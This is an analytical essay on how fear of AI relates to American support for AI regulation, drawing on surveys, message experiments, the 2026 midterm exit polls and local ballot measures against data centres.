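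In 2023, under a Democratic president, party differences fit even less well with the idea that fear of AI leads people to support regulation. Tech Brew (2025) reported that in Pew's surveys of 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI. By 2025 the two parties were level, at 50% and 51%. Yet in April 2023, Rethink Priorities found Democrats more favourable than Republicans to a federal agency that would regulate AI as the FDA regulates medicines. Roniger, who has studied emotional appeals in messages about AI risk, also noticed that Republicans saw more risk but supported regulation less.

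Fear of AI could still affect support for regulation within each party. A Republican who fears AI may want more regulation than a Republican who doesn't, but less than a Democrat who doesn't.

### Comparing people who are otherwise alike

A regression can estimate how much support for regulation differs between people who fear AI to different degrees but are alike in the other things the survey measured, such as age, party and trust. Studies of AI opinion often report the result in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers are spread around the average.

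In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults conducted from May to July 2023. They measured perceived risk as average agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations. A person one standard deviation higher on this index was 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for slowing AI development (about three quarters of a point on a seven-point scale) and 0.59 standard deviations higher on support for banning advanced AI.

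These associations are large for survey research. Adding perceived risk to a model that already included trust and demographics raised the share of variation explained from 28% to 46% for support for slowing AI down, and from 20% to 46% for support for bans. Political orientation had no significant effect in the full model.

Some of the association may arise because some respondents tend to agree with whatever they read, including both that AI is dangerous and that governments should ban it. The slowdown measure partly corrects for this, because one of its three statements opposed regulation and the researchers reversed its scores. The measures of risk and of support for bans had no such statement, which could be one reason the association was larger for bans.

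The index also combines a statement about extinction with statements about milder harms. The extinction statement got the least agreement of the four, averaging 3.9 out of 7, while the one about harm to future generations averaged 5.1. Answers to the four were closely correlated, so the index measures general alarm about AI fairly well, but it doesn't measure fear for humanity separately.

Rethink Priorities looked at extinction separately in its April 2023 survey. People who thought extinction from AI within 50 years was more likely were also more likely to support a pause on some AI research. Expecting extinction and everyday worry about AI were each positively associated with support for the FDA-style agency, but neither association was robust. Whether people expected AI to do more good than harm was a better predictor of their views on the agency.

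An estimated 70% of adults favoured the agency and 51% favoured the pause, so the agency already had many supporters who did not expect extinction. Expecting extinction could still matter to support for the agency, even though the link between them was weak. The age pattern resembled YouGov's, with older people thinking extinction less likely but the oldest group most supportive of a pause. Women were more sceptical than men that AI would become more intelligent than people, but they were also more supportive of a pause.

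*Governing Artificial Intelligence* has the largest of these regressions, covering 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, about 2,000 of them Americans. On a seven-point scale of agreement that AI "requires regulation", people who saw AI mainly as a risk to society scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity. In another version of the model, the odds of agreeing at all were about 1.7 times as high for people who saw a high risk. That difference would raise a 70% chance of supporting regulation to about 80%.

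That is a moderate effect, about as large as the difference between people over 65 and those under 35, or between the most and least educated. Support also didn't rise steadily with perceived risk, since people who placed AI exactly midway between opportunity and risk supported regulation slightly less than those who saw mostly opportunity. Perhaps respondents without much of an opinion choose the middle of every scale, which would lower the neutral group's average support.

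| Study | Measure of fear | Policy | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock and colleagues, US, 2023 | Four harms, including extinction | Slowing AI development | 0.49 SD per SD of fear |
| Bullock and colleagues, US, 2023 | Four harms, including extinction | Banning advanced AI | 0.59 SD per SD of fear |
| Rethink Priorities, US, 2023 | Extinction within 50 years | Pausing some AI research | Positive |
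| Rethink Priorities, US, 2023 | Extinction within 50 years | Federal agency like the FDA | Positive, but not robust |
| *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, seven countries, 2025 | Risk rather than opportunity for society | Agreement that AI requires regulation | 0.63 points out of 7, high risk against low |

None of these studies measures fear of job loss by itself. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* comes closest by including occupation, and it found no significant difference in support between professionals, manual workers and people outside the labour force. But occupation is a poor measure of worry about job loss, because a translator and a surgeon are both professionals, yet the translator has much more reason to fear for her income.

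### Experiments with headlines and speeches

Regressions can't show that fear comes first, or that the researchers measured everything that matters. Randomised experiments avoid both problems.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on extinction messages covered here. The experiments tested whether talk of extinction makes people forget about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Between February and June 2024, Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people through the online platform Prolific for three studies. All were Americans except 1,500 Britons in the second study.

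One group of participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

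The extinction headlines modestly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second study, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the third study found no such drop. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

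Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for policy, asking about a petition for responsible AI development in their first study and adding questions on AI governance in their second. But their article reports effects only on beliefs about AI's capabilities and the likelihood and impact of its harms, the outcomes needed to test the distraction claim. It therefore shows that headlines can increase fear for humanity, but not whether that increase leads people to support regulation.

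An effect on policy might be hard to detect anyway. Suppose answers on the five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, so that a shift of 0.25 is about 0.2 standard deviations. If the entire association that Bullock and colleagues found for slowing down were causal, support would rise by 0.2 × 0.49, or about 0.1 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, an experiment needs this many people in each:

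*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Reliably detecting an effect of *d* = 0.1 takes about 1,570 people per group. A study of 3,000 people split equally between four groups would miss an effect of this size about half the time. YouGov's 2023 wording experiment, with roughly 330 people per version, was far too small to show whether fear affects support for regulation.

The experimental evidence on job loss is better. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read either no statement or one of three invented political statements about automation and AI. The pessimistic statement predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, the optimistic one predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and the balanced one mentioned both possibilities.

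In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement also made people 12 percentage points more likely to mention job losses when explaining their view, so they had evidently taken in the message.

However, the pessimistic politician's statement ended with a pledge to protect workers, and the optimistic politician's with a pledge to promote AI. Readers may have responded to the promised remedy as well as to the gloomy forecast, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

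Intervention also covers much more than regulation, including retraining and income support. When Battiston and colleagues asked which policies people preferred, all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for constraints on technology companies, at the edge of statistical significance. Reading about AI may have been enough to increase this support, whether or not the text was alarming.

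Other experiments test more directly whether the prospect of job loss affects support for regulation. Battiston and colleagues describe one by Anelli and co-authors (2025), who showed workers videos of language models performing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not support for conventional redistribution. Bullock and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Heinrich and Witko, in which describing AI as a replacement for workers increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology.

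Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), a team from campaign and policy organisations, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk had the least. Mobilising people is harder than getting them to agree with a policy in a survey. In the Battiston experiment, almost 43% of people said they would sign a petition about AI, but only about 3% did. A message could therefore change people's survey answers without getting them to act.

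*Governing Artificial Intelligence* includes an experiment that randomly varied the proposed rules rather than people's fear of AI. Respondents compared nine pairs of invented proposals that differed in their purpose, in whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and in whether they applied nationally or internationally. They chose proposals meant to protect people's safety 12 percentage points more often than ones meant to promote innovation. This preference was stronger among people who saw AI as a risk. Americans also preferred government rules to rules written by firms, but had no clear preference between national and international ones.

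### Fear, distrust or a default preference

At least three things could explain why fear of AI and support for regulation go together. Fear may lead people to want rules. Distrust of AI companies may cause both the fear and the support. Or most people may want rules for any powerful new technology, and fear may increase that support only slightly.

Distrust of companies explains less of the link between fear of AI and support for regulation than one might expect. If distrust caused both, people who trusted companies equally should want similar rules however much they feared AI. In the data that Bullock and colleagues used, the correlation between perceived risk and support for slowing AI was 0.60, and the association fell only to 0.49 when trust and demographics were held constant. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, people with high trust in technology firms were no less supportive of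 regulation than people with low trust.

Distrust of AI companies may still lead people to want a slowdown partly by making them more afraid of AI. The link between distrusting companies and wanting a slowdown weakened by about half when Bullock and colleagues added perceived risk to their model. This could be because people who think companies put profit before safety conclude that AI is dangerous and want it slowed for that reason. The result would also be consistent with people becoming afraid of AI first and then losing trust in the companies that make it.

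Trust in government had a separate, smaller effect. Among people with similar levels of fear, those with more confidence in government supported a slowdown more, by 0.16 standard deviations. Two of the three questions behind this measure were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so it reflects belief that rules would work as much as it reflects trust. The effect was half as large when measured with only the question about trust. These results support the idea that frightened people want federal action only if they expect it to help.

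The default preference for regulation seems to account for most of the support. If every citizen in the Annenberg survey had answered like those who expected equal good and harm from AI, the share saying the government had done too little would have been 57% instead of 65%. If everyone had answered like the most optimistic, it would have been 43%. Even on the generous assumption that pessimism caused the whole difference between 43% and 65%, about two thirds of the support would have existed without it.

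Much of the public already wanted more regulation of AI before the issue became a priority for them. Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026. Over the same period, support for more regulation rose only from 60% to 66%.

A default preference like this may be weak. People who support regulating AI because cars and medicines are regulated might change their minds on hearing what a particular rule would cost, while people who think their children's lives are at stake probably wouldn't. Fear could therefore matter more for drastic measures, as it did when Rethink Priorities asked about a pause. If so, a politician who convinced voters that AI will not cause extinction would weaken support for halting its development, but most voters would still want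 companies to test their products.

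## The 2026 midterm elections and the federal response

Democrats won control of Congress on November 3, 2026, and voters in ten states used local ballot measures to block or restrict data centres. In exit polls, more than half of voters called data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but only 1% to 3% named AI or data centres when asked for a single issue. People who opposed data centres mostly objected to higher power bills and the effects on their towns. Some also worried about AI itself, but there is little sign that fear of extinction decided many votes. The federal government had set no binding safety rules for advanced AI before the election, and Trump has since said his administration opposes "robust regulation".

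### Federal policy before the vote

The Trump administration began by trying to reduce regulation. Fortune (2025) reported that Trump signed an order in December 2025 intended to limit state AI rules. The day before, at a White House event with technology executives, he had promised "total dominance in technology".

In 2026 the administration relied on executive action and voluntary promises. Trump signed an executive order on AI in June and held a summit at the end of September with representatives of Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, as Mousicos reported. Around the same time, several AI companies agreed to voluntary safety principles. On October 4 Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

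These steps are all weaker than a law. An executive order directs federal agencies, but it can't impose new duties on companies unless an existing law allows it, and any later president can revoke it. Companies can abandon a voluntary commitment when a competitor pulls ahead, which is when the commitment matters most. A task force can coordinate agencies and give advice, but it can't make rules on its own authority.

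Some members of Congress wanted to go much further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Reason explained in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had also proposed pausing data centre construction to slow AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*. Neither bill has become law.

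As of October 30, Congress had not required AI companies to test their most powerful systems or keep them under human control, though most voters supported both ideas in polls. It had passed the Take It Down Act of 2025, which made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, so Mousicos's statement that day that no federal AI laws had been passed was slightly too sweeping.

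### How voters rated Trump, Congress and the parties

In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of registered voters said the Trump administration wasn't taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and 54% said the same of Congress. AP-NORC found that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. The Reuters/Ipsos result is more informative about policy because "not seriously enough" implies that people wanted more action. Someone could disapprove of Trump's handling because he called the danger a hoax, because his administration supported data centres, or because they disliked him.

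Dissatisfaction with the government didn't give either party a clear advantage on AI. An NBC News poll in March found that voters trusted neither party on the issue, and the New York Times/Siena poll in September found a small edge for Republicans. The Rainey Center, a policy organisation, found that 38% trusted Democrats and 37% trusted Republicans on AI, while 38% trusted each party on data centres.

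According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026), voters in battleground districts gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres by Election Day, though neither party had led on the issue in August. Hart Research conducted the post-election survey, and Climate Power, a clean-energy campaign group, released the results. Opinion may really have moved, since Democrats spent heavily on advertisements about data centres. But people who have just voted for a party may be more inclined to say they trust it, and Climate Power has an interest in persuading Democrats that the issue helped them.

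In the Rainey Center's poll, which dealt largely with data centres, 61% wanted Congress to turn a voluntary pledge into binding law, while 15% thought the pledge was enough. The poll didn't directly measure what voters thought of the AI companies' safety principles, but the result is consistent with the AI Policy Institute's finding that voters prefer required government review of advanced models to voluntary review.

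### Why 56% and 1% can both be right

Surveys taken around the election produced very different estimates of how much AI affected the vote. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in the NBC News exit poll said AI and data centres were crucial or a major factor in their vote for Congress. But when the Republican firm Cygnal asked voters after the election what drove their vote, 1% chose AI. The firm's founder, Brent Buchanan, called AI "literally the bottom option", according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

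Accounts differ on what the exit-poll question covered. Lundry describes the result as being about AI and data centres, but Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describe it as being about "AI data centers". CBS News reports that these were a major factor for over half of voters. If the question named only data centres, a voter could have answered "major factor" because of a local construction project without having any opinion about AI.

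CBS and NBC probably drew on the same interviews, so the CBS result may not independently confirm NBC's. The two networks have long shared exit-poll data through a consortium of broadcasters, and both reported that 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community. The AP Voter Poll is a better check because it is a separate survey, with about 80,000 respondents. About one in four of them called AI data centres crucial to their vote, close to the 23% in NBC's exit poll.

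| Survey | What it asked about | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | A crucial or major factor in the vote for Congress | 56% |
| NBC exit poll | A crucial factor | 23% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres as a crucial factor | About 25% |
| TrueDot.ai, October 29 | Data centres as the most important issue in the vote | 3% |
| NBC News poll, October | AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country | 3% |
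| Cygnal, after the election | AI as what drove the vote | 1% |

In the exit poll, voters could call any number of issues crucial or major. Government corruption got 90%, the cost of living 89%, the war in Iran 74%, immigration enforcement 73%, and AI and data centres 56%. These shares add up to 382%, so the average voter called almost four of the five crucial or major. By contrast, Cygnal's question, as Buchanan described it, seems to have allowed each voter only one choice from a list.

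An Ohio voter who blames a new data centre for doubling her electricity bill could call data centres a major factor in her vote and the cost of living a crucial one. If asked what drove her vote, she would choose the cost of living, so her answer would not count towards AI. If Cygnal's and NBC's respondents held the same opinions, at least 55 of the 56 points in the exit poll came from people who put something else first.

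The pre-election survey by the polling firm TrueDot.ai suggests that the question format also inflated the 56%. The firm randomly divided 1,952 registered voters into halves. When it asked the first half how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote, 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the second half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and then asked only those who said yes how much. In this half, 33% reported an influence.

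Because respondents were randomly assigned a wording, the survey is good evidence that the wording caused most of the 24-point difference. With about 976 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is roughly ±4.3 points before weighting. OpenAI paid for the survey and might have welcomed a low number because it needs data centres, but its sponsorship can't explain a gap between two random halves of the same sample. If NBC's result had shrunk in the same proportion, about 32% of voters would have called the issue a factor. This estimate is rough because the two surveys used different answer options.

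The numbers were already low in June. When Echelon Insights (2026) asked voters to choose the country's two biggest issues, 1% put AI first and 3% put it second, for a total of 4%. The Argument's poll that month found a similar 6%. The September warnings and the campaign that followed evidently didn't make AI a leading issue, though Reason argues that it is still remarkable for 3% to name data centres, which hardly anyone would have named in 2024.

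Based on this evidence, Lundry calls the midterms an affordability election in which data centres were the part voters could see, while Reason calls them a data-centre election because anger about the buildings fed a wider anger about prices. They disagree mostly about labels, since both accounts treat electricity bills as the main link between data centres and the vote. Neither suggests that voters were acting on a fear that AI would escape control.

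More voters wanted federal action on AI and data centres than based their vote on them. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after winning, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. In TrueDot.ai's survey, 10% picked data centres as a priority for Washington in 2027, while 3% called them the most important issue in their vote. More respondents picked the economy (38%) and grocery costs (27%) as priorities.

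### Whether data centres or superintelligence changed votes

Opposition to data centres crossed party lines, which limited how far it could move votes between the parties. In the CBS exit poll, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. CBS News reported that most opponents voted for Democrats, but that most Republican opponents still voted for Republicans. Part of the association between opposing data centres and voting Democratic must exist because Democrats were already more likely to oppose them.

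Several prominent opponents of data centres won. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that Democrats with hard-line positions took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown beat Jon Husted by about five points after running advertisements that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised to halt approvals of new data centres and beat Governor Greg Abbott, who had also become more sceptical of data centres.

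But these candidates ran in a very good year for Democrats, and Brown and Hinojosa might have won without mentioning data centres. According to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters wanted their vote for Congress to express opposition to Trump, and fewer than two in ten wanted it to express support. Most voters chose the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue.

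The effect is hard to isolate from campaign spending. Climate Power cited figures showing that advertisers spent $311 million on advertisements mentioning AI data centres in 137 races, with Democrats accounting for $234 million. Reason noted that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It argued that Democrats had trouble standing out because Republicans had turned against data centres too. Democrats may also have bought more of these advertisements in races they were already more likely to lose, so the comparison doesn't show that the message backfired.

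AI's supporters also spent heavily. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in funding when it launched in August 2025, and its affiliates supported candidates from both parties. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that such groups struggled to turn their money into victories.

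Opposition to superintelligence is closer than opposition to data centres to the view that AI threatens humanity. In the late-September survey that Mousicos reported, 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building superintelligence, and 61% thought people would have little or no control over it. Bryson Gillette, the public affairs firm behind the survey, defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. The exit-poll results that news organisations highlighted were about data centres, so there is no direct measure of how many of the 58% voted on the basis of their opposition. Cygnal's 1% makes it unlikely that superintelligence was the main reason for many of their votes.

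### The local ballot measures

Ballot measures are better evidence than polls of what people will do, because the votes have consequences. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, counted 41 local measures related to data centres on November 3, and the side opposing data centres won 40. Mills reported that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or helped construction. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for an independent review of large projects.

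Lundry counted 46 wins out of 47, with Harwood again the only loss. Lundry's longer list includes some rules that affect data centres without mentioning them, such as a township's decision to adopt zoning. Reason, writing the day after the election, counted two exceptions among 41. These differences don't change the overall result.

The side favouring restrictions also won by large margins, taking 73% of about 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, where the council had rezoned about 546 acres for a data centre, around 80% voted to overturn each of the four rezonings, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. In Alhambra, a city of 80,000 near Los Angeles, 83% voted to entrench the city's ban.

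The results are limited evidence of national opinion. The 260,000 votes would be well under 1% of the turnout in either of the last two midterms, which each drew more than 100 million voters. The places that voted also weren't a random sample, since measures reached the ballot where developers had proposed something or residents had organised against it, and 21 of the 47 measures were in Ohio. Still, the 73% is close to the 76% who told exit pollsters that they opposed a data centre in their community, so the towns that voted may not have been very unusual.

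The votes also did not divide neatly by party. According to Mills, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between the Democratic and Republican areas that passed restrictions.

How the measure worked made more difference. Lundry's averages show support for restriction falling as the question moved from a building to a procedure.

| Type of measure | Number | Average restrictive vote |
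|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on having data centres locally | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power threshold | 14 | 71% |
| Procedure that doesn't mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

The last group includes Harwood, and without it the average is 57%. These rules also applied to other developments, so a person could dislike data centres but not want a public hearing for every large warehouse. Another measure, in Perry, Ohio, required big data centres seeking a tax break to post a bond, and passed with 87% of the vote.

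### Fear for humanity, fear for jobs or the electricity bill

A local ban on data centres does little to reduce the risk of extinction, because the company can build somewhere else. A frightened voter might still support a ban in the hope that enough bans would slow AI down. But if that were the usual motive, people should object to data centres wherever companies build them.

Lundry cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. So at least 25% opposed a data centre in their town without opposing data centres nationally. Fox News' September poll found a similar pattern.

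Opposition to data centres also rose without a matching rise in fear of AI. In its summer survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 61% of adult citizens opposed a local data centre, up 12 points in four months. It also found that 39% expected AI to have a negative impact on the country and 68% said the government had done too little to regulate it. Neither figure had changed significantly since the spring. Something other than growing alarm about AI must explain most of the increase in opposition, though the survey ended before the September warnings.

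Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC report in which, even among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, 40% opposed a data centre within ten miles of their home, while 27% wanted companies to pause advanced AI. Nearly 55% wanted companies to keep developing AI while Congress worked on regulations, so wanting development to continue doesn't imply wanting no rules.

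When TrueDot.ai asked voters what worried them about data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills, the most common answer. AI harms and strain on the electricity grid each got 15%, and water use got 13%. "AI harms" could mean lost jobs, faked videos or extinction, so fear for humanity can account for only part of that 15%. Press accounts of the ballot measures report similar concerns. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and the economic impact of AI. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution.

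In the Rainey Center's poll, net support for data centres rose by 31 points after voters learned that modern ones recycle their water. A voter whose main objection was that AI might kill everyone would have no reason to be reassured by this. Voters heard the favourable fact without an opposing argument, so the result probably exaggerates how easily a real campaign could win people over.

Electricity bills may be only part of people's objection to data centres. Harvard's Salata Institute found that the apparent link between expected electricity prices and views of data centres fell by about half after researchers accounted for pollution, jobs, growth and community quality of life. Quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor measured. This doesn't necessarily conflict with TrueDot.ai's result, because people may find it easier to name a power bill than a general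 feeling that their town will get worse.

Some evidence, however, links opposition to data centres with concerns about AI. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked people how far various factors, including AI development, had influenced their judgement of local data centres, and found that most weighed five or more. Brookings also connects the opposition to fears about AI taking jobs and people losing agency. Persily thought that people's concerns about bills and water were reasonable in themselves, but that general anxiety about AI also affected how they saw the buildings.

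Fear for jobs appeared more clearly in the campaign than fear for humanity. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard young union members in Michigan worry that AI would end the careers they were just starting. Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". The second complaint is that the buildings offer few jobs, which is different from fearing that AI will take existing ones. Either concern could lead someone to vote against a data centre, so the results don't show how many voters held each.

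Some of the anger was about political power. In TrueDot.ai's survey, 28% said "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the data centres themselves. In Wilmington, the council had approved the rezonings before voters overturned them. Mamo likewise thought voters were angry less about one particular use of AI than about a world that seemed to be slipping out of their control. A voter who felt this way might well agree with a pollster that AI needs human control without having extinction in mind.

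### What Trump and Congress have done since November 3

President Trump has sent mixed signals on AI regulation since early November, when he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", while acknowledging that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). The two statements are compatible if by "guardrails" he means voluntary commitments or very light rules. In neither statement did he offer the mandatory testing that most voters say they want.

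Before the vote, Trump kept defending data centres while politicians in both parties backed away from them. PBS News reported that he thought mayors and governors should want them for the jobs and tax revenue, and that data centres needed only "a little public relations help".

In Congress, supporters of strict AI rules have announced plans for the next session. Casar said in November that a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, should be a priority. The ban is narrower than the bill he and Sanders introduced in September, but it directly targets loss of control of AI. In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again demanded a pause and a ban, as Newsweek reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI* (2026).

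Other groups want the new majority to act on what voters complained about most. Climate Power has urged Democrats to make technology companies pay for the power they use, run new data centres on clean energy and give communities a say over projects. It also wants Congress to investigate the tax breaks and pollution exemptions that data centres receive. The group says at least 14 Democratic governors have already acted on or proposed rules about clean energy and costs. None of these policies would prevent a company from training an AI system that nobody could control.

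Some advocates want Congress to regulate AI itself. Nick Penniman of Issue One, a political reform group, called for product-liability rules and a federal agency able to evaluate AI systems before release. Persily argued that existing liability law could handle some specific harms but would be inadequate for an existential risk. A company can't compensate anyone for human extinction, so the threat of lawsuits does little to prevent it. Persily also suggested testing before release and incident reporting.

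When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats won't be able to pass such laws alone, even with a majority. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto by Trump takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber. Strict federal rules will therefore need substantial Republican support. The Republicans who won in November were elected by voters who mostly objected to a data centre nearby but supported the party anyway.
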